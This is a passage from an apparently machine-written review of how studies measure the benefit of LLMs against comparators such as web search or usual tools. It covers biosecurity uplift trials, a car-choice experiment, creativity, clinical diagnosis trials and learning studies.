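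Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a good task is one that almost nobody in the control group can complete. They suggest making tasks harder, if necessary, with time limits, missing materials or mislabeled samples. The Active Site trial met this standard but still had low statistical power, because most participants with LLMs failed too. A low completion rate in the control group is useful only if AI could plausibly help more people finish, and obstacles added to lower that rate may make the task less like anything an attacker would face.

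A larger pilot would help researchers choose a suitable task, but these studies are already expensive. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The trial's co-author considers the control result valuable in its own right because experts had disagreed about what novices could do without AI. Later trials can now use the rate measured in the control group as a starting point.

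### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, found a much larger effect with the same kind of comparator. They gave biology novices difficult problems on a computer, drawn from eight sets of test questions and coding tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. In the control condition they could search the web but not use LLMs, while in the other condition they could also use several LLMs together.

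Novices with LLMs were reported to be 4.16 times more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% for the control group, which makes it roughly three and a half times as high. Novices with LLMs did better on seven of the eight sets. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, they averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the control group.

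The exception was a long virology task, on which the control group scored 58% and the LLM group scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that the task therefore tested reading rather than searching for information. If so, one well-chosen document made the comparator strong enough to eliminate the benefit of the LLMs. The evidence is only suggestive, because about 15 people did the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions.

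The study had two small cohorts. Ten people without science backgrounds answered most of the questions, alternating between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds each typically did one coding or long-form task in a single condition. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, describes both this study and the Active Site trial as randomized controlled trials, but alternating conditions in a fixed order is not random assignment.

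Alternating between conditions lets each person serve as their own comparison, so differences in ability matter less. But one condition can affect the other. A participant might learn something from an LLM and use it on the next control task, which would shrink the measured gain, or put in less effort after losing access to the LLM, which would inflate it. Participants could stop when they were no longer making progress, so discouragement could easily have affected the results. Because ten people supplied most of the answers, the study provides better evidence about performance on these questions than about how much novices vary.

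Models working alone often outperformed novices using them. On a molecular biology test, LLMs alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices with LLMs. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 61% and 42%. Novices with LLMs outperformed the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, but a few participants found some of its questions online.

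Comparing people who use a model with the model alone estimates what the people contribute. On several of these tests, people using the model did worse than the model alone, possibly because they rejected correct answers or asked poor questions. The measured uplift could therefore grow as users learn when to trust a model, even if the model stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with LLMs beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not LLMs, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices had up to 90 minutes on the multiple-choice tests, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra time. Participants also knew which condition they were in, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting expectations could have affected the main comparison. They believe that no placebo for an LLM exists.

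### Why the two results differ

Both studies used leading models from around mid-2025, so model generation does not explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers expressed their results. The table below shows the main figures on the same two scales.

| Outcome | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio of success rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
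| Cell culture (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Computer-based problems (Zhang and colleagues) | About 5% | Just over 17% | About 3.5 | 4.16 |

The gains in cell culture and the computer-based problems are both about 13 percentage points, but they differ greatly as ratios because the control rates are far apart.

The control rate can't explain the first row, however, because it was about as low there as in the computer-based study. The two studies measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted each answer separately, so a participant who got one question right and nine wrong still added to the score. Hong and colleagues required the same person to succeed at three tasks. Only 12 of the 77 people in the LLM arm succeeded at molecular cloning, so at most 12 could have completed all three tasks, however much the models helped with the other two.

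The LLMs could also do more of the work in the computer-based study than in the laboratory. An LLM can write the complete answer to a test question, and 80.5% of the participants with LLMs in that study asked for direct answers at some point. In the laboratory, an LLM could advise a novice about growing cells, but the novice still had to handle the cells without contaminating them. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn such skills better from demonstrations than from text.

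An internet-only control can be a demanding comparison in one study and an easy one in another. The control group in the laboratory trial still had YouTube, which participants in both arms found the most helpful resource. On the virology troubleshooting test, even experts with web access scored only 22%. A search engine is a weak comparator on questions that experts struggle to answer with it.

Differences between the participants may also explain part of the gap. Some people in the computer-based study had worked on evaluating language models and may have been better at getting help from them than the students in the laboratory.

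I expect a model that does well in the computer-based test to help with planning and troubleshooting before it helps novices finish physical work.

### Whether read-only web access is realistic

Participants in the Active Site trial could read online forums but could not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. Critics object that a real attacker would not face these limits. Someone trying to learn laboratory skills without AI could ask questions on a forum, contact a scientist or find a teacher, so the internet-only arm may have had less help than a real attacker would.

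Hong and colleagues adopted the rule for both arms to keep participants from getting live help from other people. The trial is therefore a fair test of what LLMs add for someone working alone, but what they would add for someone with human help is harder to judge. Suppose that 7% of novices succeed with the web, 14% with the web and an LLM, 20% with the web and a helpful expert, and 22% with all three. The LLM then adds 7 percentage points for a person working alone and only 2 for a person with an expert. But the gain could also be larger for the person with an expert if the LLM helped them understand the expert's answers.

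One proposed solution is to let both arms use every realistic resource, including other people, and to give only one arm LLMs. This would measure the effect of LLMs on attackers who have help, but it would need a larger sample because participants would vary widely in how much expert help they found. The people they contacted might also use chatbots to write their replies, which would bring AI into the control group. An ethics board might reasonably ask whether those people had agreed to be part of an experiment.

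Working alone is also realistic for some attackers, since asking for help can expose a plan. Romero-Severson and colleagues kept their participants apart because they had an isolated individual in mind, and they say that studying groups would need a different design. Read-only access seems a reasonable baseline for a secretive individual but a poor one for an organization that can recruit trained people.

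Other features of the laboratory trial may matter more than the ban on posting. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. It also paid participants by the hour and stopped after eight weeks, while an attacker might be more determined and have more time. Supplying the laboratory and materials raises the trial's success rates relative to an attacker's, while the hourly pay and time limit lower them. Either difference could also change the gap between the arms.

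Removing the safety classifiers gave the LLM arm an advantage that public users lacked. This may have made less difference than it seems, because 89.6% of the participants with LLMs in the computer-based study gave no indication in their written comments of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, though.

The choice of novices as participants could matter most. Someone with partial training can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, so an LLM might help them past an obstacle that would stop a beginner. The co-author writing for METR recommends starting pilots with experts now, but expects these to be substantially harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for original research than for an established laboratory task.

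## Search engines and usual tools as the comparison at work and in health decisions

Search engines are also a common comparator for everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or thinking of a gift. Medical trials more often have the control group keep using its usual tools. These may include a search engine, but they differ from person to person and change over the years.

### Choosing a car with a search engine or an LLM

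Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) built both of the tools they compared in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They recruited 90 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined running a city delivery service and made five choices, each between two SUVs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space relative to its length, so every question had a right answer. One group used a search engine based on Microsoft's Bing, which returned a list of links. The other used a tool based on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences.

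The tools were alike in most other ways. Both groups had a short tutorial, a notepad and up to ten searches per question, and the LLM tool could not hold a conversation. These similarities make it more likely that any difference between the groups came from the answers, although the LLM group knew its tool used AI.

| Outcome | Search engine | LLM tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
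| Average searches per question | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four routine questions | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on a question where the LLM tended to err | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

LLM users often named both vehicles and asked for the ratio in a single query, while many search users looked up one vehicle at a time. The difference in accuracy on routine questions was not statistically significant, so the main benefit there was speed.

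Spatharioti and colleagues used the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the fifth question because GPT-3.5 tended to report its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Of the 51 people with the LLM tool, the 27 who received wrong information all chose the wrong car, and the 24 who received correct information all chose the right one. None of the 27 rephrased the question or checked the answer. The 11 people who split the problem into four or more queries all got correct information, whereas most of those misled by a single query had pasted in the whole question. Both groups rated their tool about equally reliable, so the LLM users apparently did not notice the errors.

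Whether the LLM tool is more accurate than search overall depends on p, the share of questions that mislead the model. Using the percentages in the table, expected accuracy is 95.3 − 48.3p with the LLM tool and 92.3 + 0.7p with search. Misleading questions would therefore cancel the LLM tool's 3-point advantage on other questions if they made up about 6% of the total, and that advantage may itself be due to chance. The researchers set p at 0.2 in the experiment, but p is probably lower now because newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind than GPT-3.5. Each mistake may reduce accuracy as much as before if people still don't check the model's answers.

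### Highlighting uncertain answers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave all 120 participants an LLM tool, this time based on GPT-3, and varied only the color of the numbers in its answers. One group saw plain text, another saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable numbers in green. On a question where the model tended to err, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of the red-only group and 58% of the group with both colors.

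Highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. In the plain-text group, 19 people asked for a full comparison on both the second and third questions, and only two of them followed up on either. With highlighting, 5 of the 24 people who asked for a full comparison on the second question, where the model was usually right, followed up. On the third question, where the model was usually wrong, 15 of 31 did.

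The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third question, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. In ordinary use, a model may give a wrong number with high confidence or repeat it when asked again, and highlighting would then help less.

This experiment compared an LLM with highlighting to the same LLM without it, so the result does not show whether a highlighted LLM is as accurate as a search engine. Search users scored 93% on a similar question in the first experiment, which suggests that highlighting closed only part of the gap. However, Spatharioti and colleagues caution against comparing the two experiments directly, because the experiments used different models.

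*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) showed 4,927 US adults identical text, labeled as either AI-generated or ordinary search results, to isolate the effect of knowing that an answer comes from AI. On average, people trusted the text less when they thought it came from AI. Highlighting the AI's confidence lowered trust further, whether that confidence was high or low. Spatharioti and colleagues found no significant effect of highlighting on perceived reliability, but their groups were much smaller.

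### Creative ideas with ChatGPT, Google or nothing

A three-arm trial can show how much of a chatbot's benefit people could have got from a search engine. Lee and Chung (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, asked participants for creative ideas, such as a gift for a teenager or a new use for unwanted items. Participants used ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), Google or no technology. According to a University of Houston press release, *New UH/Rice Study Says ChatGPT Could Help People with Creativity*, ordinary people and business experts rated the ideas without knowing which arm had produced them. The ChatGPT arm's ideas got higher ratings than those from either of the other arms.

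The share of the gain that remains over search is:

(ChatGPT score − Google score) / (ChatGPT score − score with nothing)

The invented report-writing scores used earlier give a share of 12/22, or 55%. The share would be 100% if Google added nothing, and more than 100% if Google made people's ideas worse.

Lee and Chung's results imply a share above zero, since ChatGPT beat both Google and no technology. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the analysis and got the same results, with advantages for ChatGPT of between 0.32 and 1.88 standard deviations. The share can't be calculated from this range, which covers different tasks and both comparators. It requires each task's average scores with ChatGPT, Google and no technology. Even with those averages, if ChatGPT's gain over no technology is small,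 a little noise in that gain changes the share a lot, because the gain is the denominator.

Most of the creativity in the ChatGPT arm may have come from the model rather than the participants. Raters considered ChatGPT's ideas about equally creative whether or not participants had modified them. Prochazka and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how long people spent and how creative their ideas were (r = −0.08). The experiments may therefore have come close to comparing the model's own ideas with those of people who could use Google.

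Which arm does best also depends on the outcome measured. Nave, Meincke and Terwiesch (2024) agree that ChatGPT produced more creative ideas on average than web search or no help, but found that it made them less diverse. When people were asked to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared overlapping concepts, according to Axios' *Study* (2025). This may not matter to someone who needs one good gift idea, but a company that collects a hundred ideas and develops the best one might do better with a hundred people using Google.

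BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows* describes an experiment that compared working with ChatGPT to working with Google or a human partner. People who used ChatGPT gave it most of the credit for their ideas, while those who used Google credited themselves.

### Doctors with their usual resources

Medical trials usually let the control group keep its normal tools and give the other group a chatbot as well. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 US doctors this way in late 2023. Both groups could use their normal patient-care resources, such as Google and the medical reference service UpToDate, and one group also had GPT-4. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six descriptions of real cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next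 steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

Median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial did not show that the two conditions were equivalent.

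GPT-4 working alone scored a median of 92%, so the doctors had plenty of room to improve. It therefore seems more likely that the difference was small because the doctors failed to get the model's best answers, or failed to use them, than because good references made the comparator strong and left them little to gain. The researchers had also carefully developed the prompt they gave the model, something the doctors had not done.

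Goh also led *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a trial in which 92 doctors made decisions about treatment and testing. The comparator was the same, but this time GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Adjusting for time reduced the gain to 5.4 points, and separately adjusting for answer length reduced it to 3.7 points. Graders gave credit for correct content without penalizing errors, which may have favored longer answers.

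Doctors using GPT-4 took longer, so it may have helped partly by making them slow down. The researchers suggest testing this with a group that has no LLM but is prompted to pause and consider other factors. This would work better than the statistical adjustment for time, which treats time as separate from the chatbot even though the chatbot changed it.

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) suggests that the two trials may have differed because of their tasks, the information available, the scoring, or how the doctors interacted with the model. Later trials kept a similar comparator. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a customized GPT with 70 clinicians. The AI and the clinician each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*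 (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o to half of 68 students diagnosing joint and immune diseases.

| Trial | Usual resources | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if second | 90% |
| *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* | 32.4% | 77.5% | Below 77.5% |

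The scores come from different cases and scoring methods, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The students' gain of 45 points is by far the largest. They may have had harder cases for their level, but a reference work is also less useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look up. "Usual resources" can therefore be a weak comparator for students and a strong one for experienced doctors, even if both groups can use the same websites.

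### When the usual tools include AI

Goh and colleagues told their control group not to use LLMs. Of the 25 doctors in that group, 12 already used LLMs more than once a month, though not necessarily for patients, so the control condition may have removed a tool that some of them would otherwise have used.

This problem has grown since then. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* cites a March 2026 report in which 74% of physicians said they used AI daily. The figure may be somewhat too high, since the report comes from Doximity, which has its own medical AI product. Even so, a control group without AI no longer represents how most American doctors work.

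*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used two versions of the usual tools as comparators. The 2026 version of the study includes a trial in which 101 US doctors each wrote plans for six cases that a general doctor might refer to a specialist. Each doctor did two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The order varied between doctors.

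Doctors scored higher with GPT-5.4, or with any tools they chose, than with conventional resources. In the free-choice condition, they used OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, for 22.3% of their answers and other outside chatbots for 19.8%, according to OpenEvidence (2026), the company that makes the tool.

Comparing GPT-5.4 with conventional resources estimates what it adds for doctors who otherwise have no AI. A hospital whose doctors already use OpenEvidence would learn more from comparing GPT-5.4 with free choice. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and free choice only against conventional resources. Both did better than conventional resources, but this does not show whether one was better than the other.

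Some doctors with access to GPT-5.4 never consulted it, and those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. They often left out good recommendations the model had made. Doctors who used AI scored further ahead of those who didn't, but they had chosen to use it, so differences in skill or case difficulty could explain some of that gap.

Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who did nothing. Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI models working alone. The comparison matters where patients wait a long time for a specialist, but it would greatly overstate a chatbot's benefit in a clinic where patients can see a specialist the same day.

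### Usual care in Kenyan clinics

Most of these trials used written cases, but *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM with real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. For 52 of them, the electronic records system included GPT-4o, which reviewed the notes during each visit and flagged possible problems in green, yellow or red. The control group used the same system with this feature switched off, plus the clinics' routine sources of information.

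Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM arm and 2.0% in the control arm. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure in the LLM arm were 0.77 times those in the control arm, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, the value for no difference. The adjustment changed the direction of the result because the arms had different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the LLM arm and 401 to the control arm.

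The estimated effect was about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that the LLM improved the officers' written diagnoses and treatment plans.

Usual care was a strong comparator in this trial. The company that runs the clinics already audits its officers' work and gives them feedback, which Agweyu and colleagues think left less room for improvement. The same LLM might help more in clinics without these checks, so a health ministry could not assume that the result applies to its own clinics, where usual care may be different.

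### Members of the public judging symptoms

Patients' usual sources of information can also serve as the comparison. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of ten medical situations. They had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and those in the control group used any source they chose.

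The LLMs working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using them identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. As in the first trial by Goh and colleagues, the model alone performed much better than people using it. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details.

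A source that control participants choose themselves may also contain AI. When Li and Aral ran thousands of real queries through Google, 51% of health queries returned an AI-generated answer, compared with 5% of shopping queries. A control group using Google could therefore see AI answers about half the time in a study about symptoms, but rarely in a study about buying cars.

### What "usual tools" can and cannot tell a buyer

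Usual tools are a suitable comparison for many purchasing decisions because a hospital that buys a chatbot will let its staff keep the tools they have. If some of its doctors already use AI, that should count against the purchase, because the hospital would be paying for help those doctors already have.

The disadvantage is that the control group's average combines people with different tools. Suppose doctors using reference works score 70, and those using any good chatbot score 80. If 40% of the control group already uses a chatbot, its average is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 74. Giving everyone a chatbot would raise the average by 6 points, with a gain of 10 points for the 60% who didn't have one and nothing for the rest. If chatbot use later rises to 80%, the control group's average becomes 78 and the gain falls to 2 points. Readers who see only the gains might conclude that the chatbot had got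 worse, when it is as good as before. The Copilot trial described earlier has this problem, and code completion caused a version of it in programming before chatbots existed.

Researchers can make such results easier to interpret by recording which tools the control group used, as Wu and colleagues did with a question after each case. These records show how often people used each tool but not how much it helped, because people choose tools to suit their skills and the problem. A doctor may use a chatbot only for the hardest cases, which would make it look less helpful than it is.

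## Search engines against chatbots in learning studies

A company may be happy with a chatbot that helps its staff finish sooner, even if they learn nothing from it. Learning studies measure what people know or can do afterwards, and a chatbot may do work that people need to do themselves to learn.

A search engine is a natural comparator for a chatbot because learners use both to look things up, but only the chatbot puts the material together for them. *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (Yang, Shin and colleagues, 2024) divides independent study into four steps: forming a question, collecting material, selecting what is relevant and reliable, and organizing it. A search engine mainly helps with collecting, while a chatbot also does most of the selecting and organizing.

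### The Melumad and Yun experiments

In October 2025, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun published seven experiments in *PNAS Nexus* with a total of 10,462 participants. They predicted that people would learn less deeply from a chatbot than from a web search, even if both gave them the same core facts. They reasoned that a summary keeps people from finding and combining sources themselves, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025).

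The first experiment had 1,104 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. One group researched the topic with Google and the other with ChatGPT, both for as long as they liked. Everyone then wrote advice for the friend.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who used LLM summaries spent less time learning and felt they had learned fewer new things than people who used web search. They also put less thought and time into the advice they wrote, felt less ownership of it, and produced shorter texts that were more alike. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that other participants, who did not know which tool the writers had used, rated the LLM users'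 advice as less informative and less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

Both accounts give the direction of these differences but not their size. The size matters because, with two equal groups totaling 1,104 people, a difference of only about 0.12 standard deviations would be statistically significant, and a teacher might reasonably ignore it.

The experiments also measured depth mainly through self-reports and what participants wrote, but people can know more than they write down. Participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so those who felt less invested had little reason to write everything they knew. Less factual advice could reflect less knowledge, less effort in writing, or both. A test with fixed questions would help separate these explanations, although it would miss some of the originality that Melumad and Yun wanted to measure.

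### Holding the facts or the platform constant

Besides putting the material together for the user, ChatGPT might have provided a narrower set of facts about gardening than Google did. To control for this, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 participants in their second experiment one query each and prepared the results in advance. Both groups received the same facts, one as a series of linked websites and the other as a ChatGPT-style summary. The summary group still had shallower knowledge on the same kinds of measures.

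In another experiment, everyone used Google to research how to lead a healthier life. One group used the standard results and the other used AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. The links group again produced richer advice. Because both groups used Google, differences between two companies' websites, or in how people feel about them, could not explain the result.

The way the material is presented probably matters, because different facts can't explain the second experiment's result and different platforms can't explain the Google result. But neither control rules out every other explanation. The two Google groups may have read different facts, and people in the second experiment could still tell a list of websites from a chatbot's answer.

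In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) built a search page that showed ten links, either alone or below an AI overview written from excerpts of the search results. With an accurate overview, this design would keep the platform the same and the facts similar. But Bink and colleagues were studying how people judge health claims and deliberately made the overview's answers wrong, so their results do not show how much people learn from an accurate one.

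Controls like these make a study less like ordinary use. A gardener who doesn't understand a chatbot's advice about soil can ask for a simpler explanation, but participants with one query and a prepared summary could not. The second experiment therefore compares two ways of presenting information, which may be more useful to a designer trying to improve a chatbot. A school deciding which tools to allow needs the first experiment, which compares two tools as people might use them.

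Holding the facts constant also leaves a problem with the measure of originality. People who received links could open different websites, so one might read about watering and another about pests, while everyone in the other group read the same summary. The links group's advice could therefore be more varied even if everyone understood the topic equally well.

Melumad and Yun also tested a version of ChatGPT that supplied web links with its summaries. Its users still developed shallower knowledge than Google users. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, roughly 800 people took part, and only about one in four clicked a link.

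For the other three-quarters, this was much the same as using ChatGPT without links. The experiment is good evidence that offering sources is not enough, but weak evidence about the effect of reading them. Comparing those who clicked with those who didn't would not isolate that effect, because people who click may be more curious to begin with. Researchers could instead require a randomly chosen group to open some of the sources.

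### When chatbot users spend longer

The ChatGPT users in these experiments spent less time learning, which may account for some of the difference in depth. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) found that chatbot users spent more time than search engine users, with no difference in learning. They asked 194 people to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either an assigned search engine or an assigned chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research, and explained their own position.

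| Outcome | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Critical reasoning, out of 4 | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Time with the tool | 5.5 minutes | 8.0 minutes |

Neither difference in learning was close to statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval for new arguments, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from about 0.4 fewer with the chatbot to 0.8 more. This excludes a large disadvantage for the chatbot on this measure, but not a small one.

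The extra time may have made up for a disadvantage, or the chatbot's long answers may have taken longer to read. The topics could also have hidden a difference, since most people already know the main arguments about school uniforms but probably know less about growing vegetables. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also note that a written explanation measures people's willingness to explain themselves along with their understanding, a problem their study shares with Melumad and Yun's.

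Results from other student studies are mixed. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, concluded that students using LLMs put in less mental effort than those using search engines, but worked in less depth. Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, compared the two tools with only 20 students and found that interactions with the LLM were richer but learning was not broadly better.

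### Eight days with ChatGPT or Google

Most of these studies last a single session, but Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, ran a field experiment in which people learned about nutrition and meal planning over eight days. Each morning participants received a topic, such as how to eat healthily while traveling, and used either ChatGPT or Google for at least ten minutes. They then wrote a diary entry about how they had looked for information. The Google group added a term to each search to remove Google's AI summaries.

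The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 out of 17 on the final knowledge test, and the Google group averaged 12.86. The gap is fairly large, about half a standard deviation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2.9 points worse with ChatGPT to 0.4 better. Mittal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.069, which corresponds to a one-sided test. The more usual two-sided test gives about 0.14.

Dropout is a bigger concern. Mittal and colleagues assigned 40 people to each tool, but only 14 in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group completed the study. Some found the diary too demanding, and the researchers removed others for poor entries. ChatGPT's true disadvantage could be larger than 1.24 points if frustrated users left and those who remained were the ones who got on best with it, or smaller if the people who left had already learned what they wanted.

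The groups differed most clearly on two questions. After the eight days, 95% of the Google group could interpret a nutrition label correctly, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT group, although the groups had started nearly equal at 62% and 64%. On a question about animal and plant protein, the figures were 57% and 21%. The researchers tested nine multiple-choice questions this way, and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

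In the diaries, ChatGPT users complained that they had not seen real nutrition labels, and some looked at packages in their kitchens or turned to Google. This lack of examples may explain the first difference. If so, a chatbot that showed pictures of labels might remove the difference while still doing all the selecting and organizing. The experiment didn't hold the facts or the platform constant, so it can't separate this explanation from Melumad and Yun's.

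The entries also show how differently the groups worked:

| What the diary entry described | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow question, often a personal one | 33% | 4% |
| Browsing without a specific question | 9% | 44% |
| Choosing sources by their credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Checking information against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Taking away something ready-made, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |

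These percentages cover 98 entries from the ChatGPT group and 140 from the Google group, so a few people with strong habits could have skewed them heavily. Mittal and colleagues do not claim that the habits caused the difference in scores. A ready-made meal plan may also be what someone who wants to eat better needs, even though it doesn't help them on a nutrition test.

### Adding a chatbot to search

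In all of those experiments, the chatbot replaced ordinary search results. *Search+Chat* (Yang, Urgo and colleagues, 2025) instead tested a chatbot added to search. Its 40 participants, recruited through an undergraduate mailing list, had up to 40 minutes to learn about diffusion and osmosis. Half had a search engine, and half had the same search engine with a GPT-3.5 chatbot beside it. The chatbot automatically responded to every web search with a paragraph of background, so it was hard to ignore.

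Everyone took the same 18-question test before the task, right after it and a week later. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that each person achieved:

normalized gain = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

A student whose score rises from 50% to 75% has a normalized gain of 0.5, because they learned half of what they got wrong at first. Immediately after the task, the median gain was 0.47 with search plus chat and 0.26 with search alone (p = 0.067). A week later, the medians were 0.38 and 0.17 (p = 0.208).

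Yang, Urgo and colleagues describe the later difference as less pronounced, but the gap between the medians was 0.21 both times. The higher p-value reflects how much individual scores overlapped and is weak evidence that the chatbot's advantage faded. With 20 people per group, it is also unclear whether the chatbot had any advantage. The search-only group had a higher median score before the task (61% compared with 50%, not a significant difference), and normalized gain may not fully correct for that.

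The chatbot replaced some of the students' reading even in this add-on design. Those who had it spent a median of 13 minutes on web pages, versus 21 for the search-only group, and two of them never opened a search result. If the gain is real, students can learn more from a short chatbot explanation than from eight extra minutes of reading, at least on a standard school biology topic with a multiple-choice test. The result could still be compatible with Melumad and Yun's, because a chatbot can be a good addition to search even if it is a poor substitute for it.

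### The MIT essay study

In a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, 54 people wrote essays using ChatGPT, Google search or no tools while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025) reports that the ChatGPT group had the lowest brain engagement of the three. Over several months, its members also became less diligent and often pasted in the chatbot's text. Most of them had trouble quoting from their own essays shortly after finishing, according to Make Tech Easier's *MIT researchers wired EEG sensors onto 54 people writing essays*.

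The Google group shows whether the result comes from having any online help or from ChatGPT in particular. But ordinary search only finds information, while ChatGPT can also write the essay. The MIT comparison therefore changes both how people find information and whether they have help with the writing, and the ChatGPT users' poor memory for their essays may only mean that they hadn't written much of them. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, by contrast, participants were asked to do their own writing after the research.

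In the last part of the study, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without any tools. Their brain connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked unaided from the start. Some readers took this as a sign of lasting harm. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, pointed out in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that only 18 people took part in this stage and that other explanations were possible. One is that the people who had always worked unaided had more practice at it.

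EEG also measures brain activity during a task, not how much someone has learned or how well they can think. A person who lets a chatbot draft a paragraph will naturally be less engaged in drafting it. Kosmyna herself has stressed that the study did not measure intelligence and found nothing she would call "brain rot".

### Teaching less than search and harming learning

Suppose students score 40 on a test before studying, 60 after an hour with a chatbot and 65 after an hour with a search engine. They learn less with the chatbot than with the search engine, but whether the chatbot harms their learning depends on what they would have done otherwise. A student who would have used the search engine loses 5 points, while one who would not have studied gains 20.

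Melumad and Yun's experiments compared learning with ChatGPT to learning with search. Both groups had a source of information, so the ChatGPT users could easily have known more about gardening afterwards than before.

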